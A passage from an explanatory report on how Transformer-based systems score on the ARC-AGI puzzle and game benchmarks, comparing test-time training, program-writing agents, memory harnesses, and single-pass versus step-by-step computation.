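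These results show that a model can solve a fair share of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without pretraining on internet text or billions of parameters. They don't show that a network with fixed weights can learn a new rule, because CompressARC and Vakde's model both adjust their weights to the examples in the puzzles they are tested on. Both models also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which is still well below the leading contest entries.

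### Programs that apply the rule

Many of the best systems have a Transformer write a program that a computer then runs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several independent agents write and test programs, and another agent inspects the results and revises the answer. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents try short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts. The model's weights do not change during a game. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits these scores to the combination of many design choices.

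On the puzzle above, an agent of this kind might write code that finds the shapes, compares their sizes and recolours the larger one. It could then run the code on both examples and discard it if either output was wrong. The Transformer still has to find the right combination of steps, but the computer carries them out exactly, however many there are. Passing both examples doesn't guarantee that the code follows the intended rule, because code that merely counts cells would pass too.

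Writing programs also made a large difference on the games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1% in a harness where it wrote code and attached a prediction to every batch of actions. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this method, but the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result, which inflates the total. The model's weights stayed the same in both cases. So by July 2026 a released model could work out most of the rules when it could store and test its guesses, and its 7.8% score on the hidden games had greatly understated this ability.

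Code isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in the adapter without being able to run any. It could run code only in PRO-LONG, a third set-up that ARC Prize examined separately. There it wrote a small library for each game, starting with a route-finder for a maze and then adding programs for combat and moving guards. The evidence therefore supports both explanations, for different systems. Better models account for the rise within the Standard harness, and memory accounts for most of the remaining gap in the adapter. For older or smaller models, code and repeated checking account for much of the performance.

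### One pass and many

None of the headline scores measures what a Transformer can do in a single pass. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and runs the whole network for each token. A 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells, so even a model that writes no reasoning makes hundreds of passes, and each pass can use the cells already written. In the games, the model also gets a new grid after each action, which shows whether its last guess was right.

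The scores therefore don't contradict the theorems about networks of fixed depth, or the experiments in which direct models failed on new chains of functions and step-by-step models succeeded. The rise on ARC-AGI-1 between GPT-4o and o3 fits those experiments, but o3 also had different training data, so written steps may not have caused the whole gain. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard page has a separate label, "Base LLMs", for models that answer at once without extended reasoning. Measuring how well the newest models can do this would require testing them on fresh ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with reasoning, code and retries switched off. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" doesn't measure this, because Astra could still learn over a whole game's worth of moves.

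The scores refute the claim that no system built on Transformers can infer an unfamiliar rule about objects from a few examples and apply it. They are weaker evidence about problems where a wrong guess goes unnoticed, because every ARC puzzle comes with examples for checking a rule and every game responds to each action in a fixed way. Chollet and colleagues think a task can be automated reliably when its results can be checked like this and the training data contains enough relevant knowledge. ARC Prize declined to call Astra a general intelligence, citing the games' narrow format and closed-ended goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the discovery of rules that a designer has already written.
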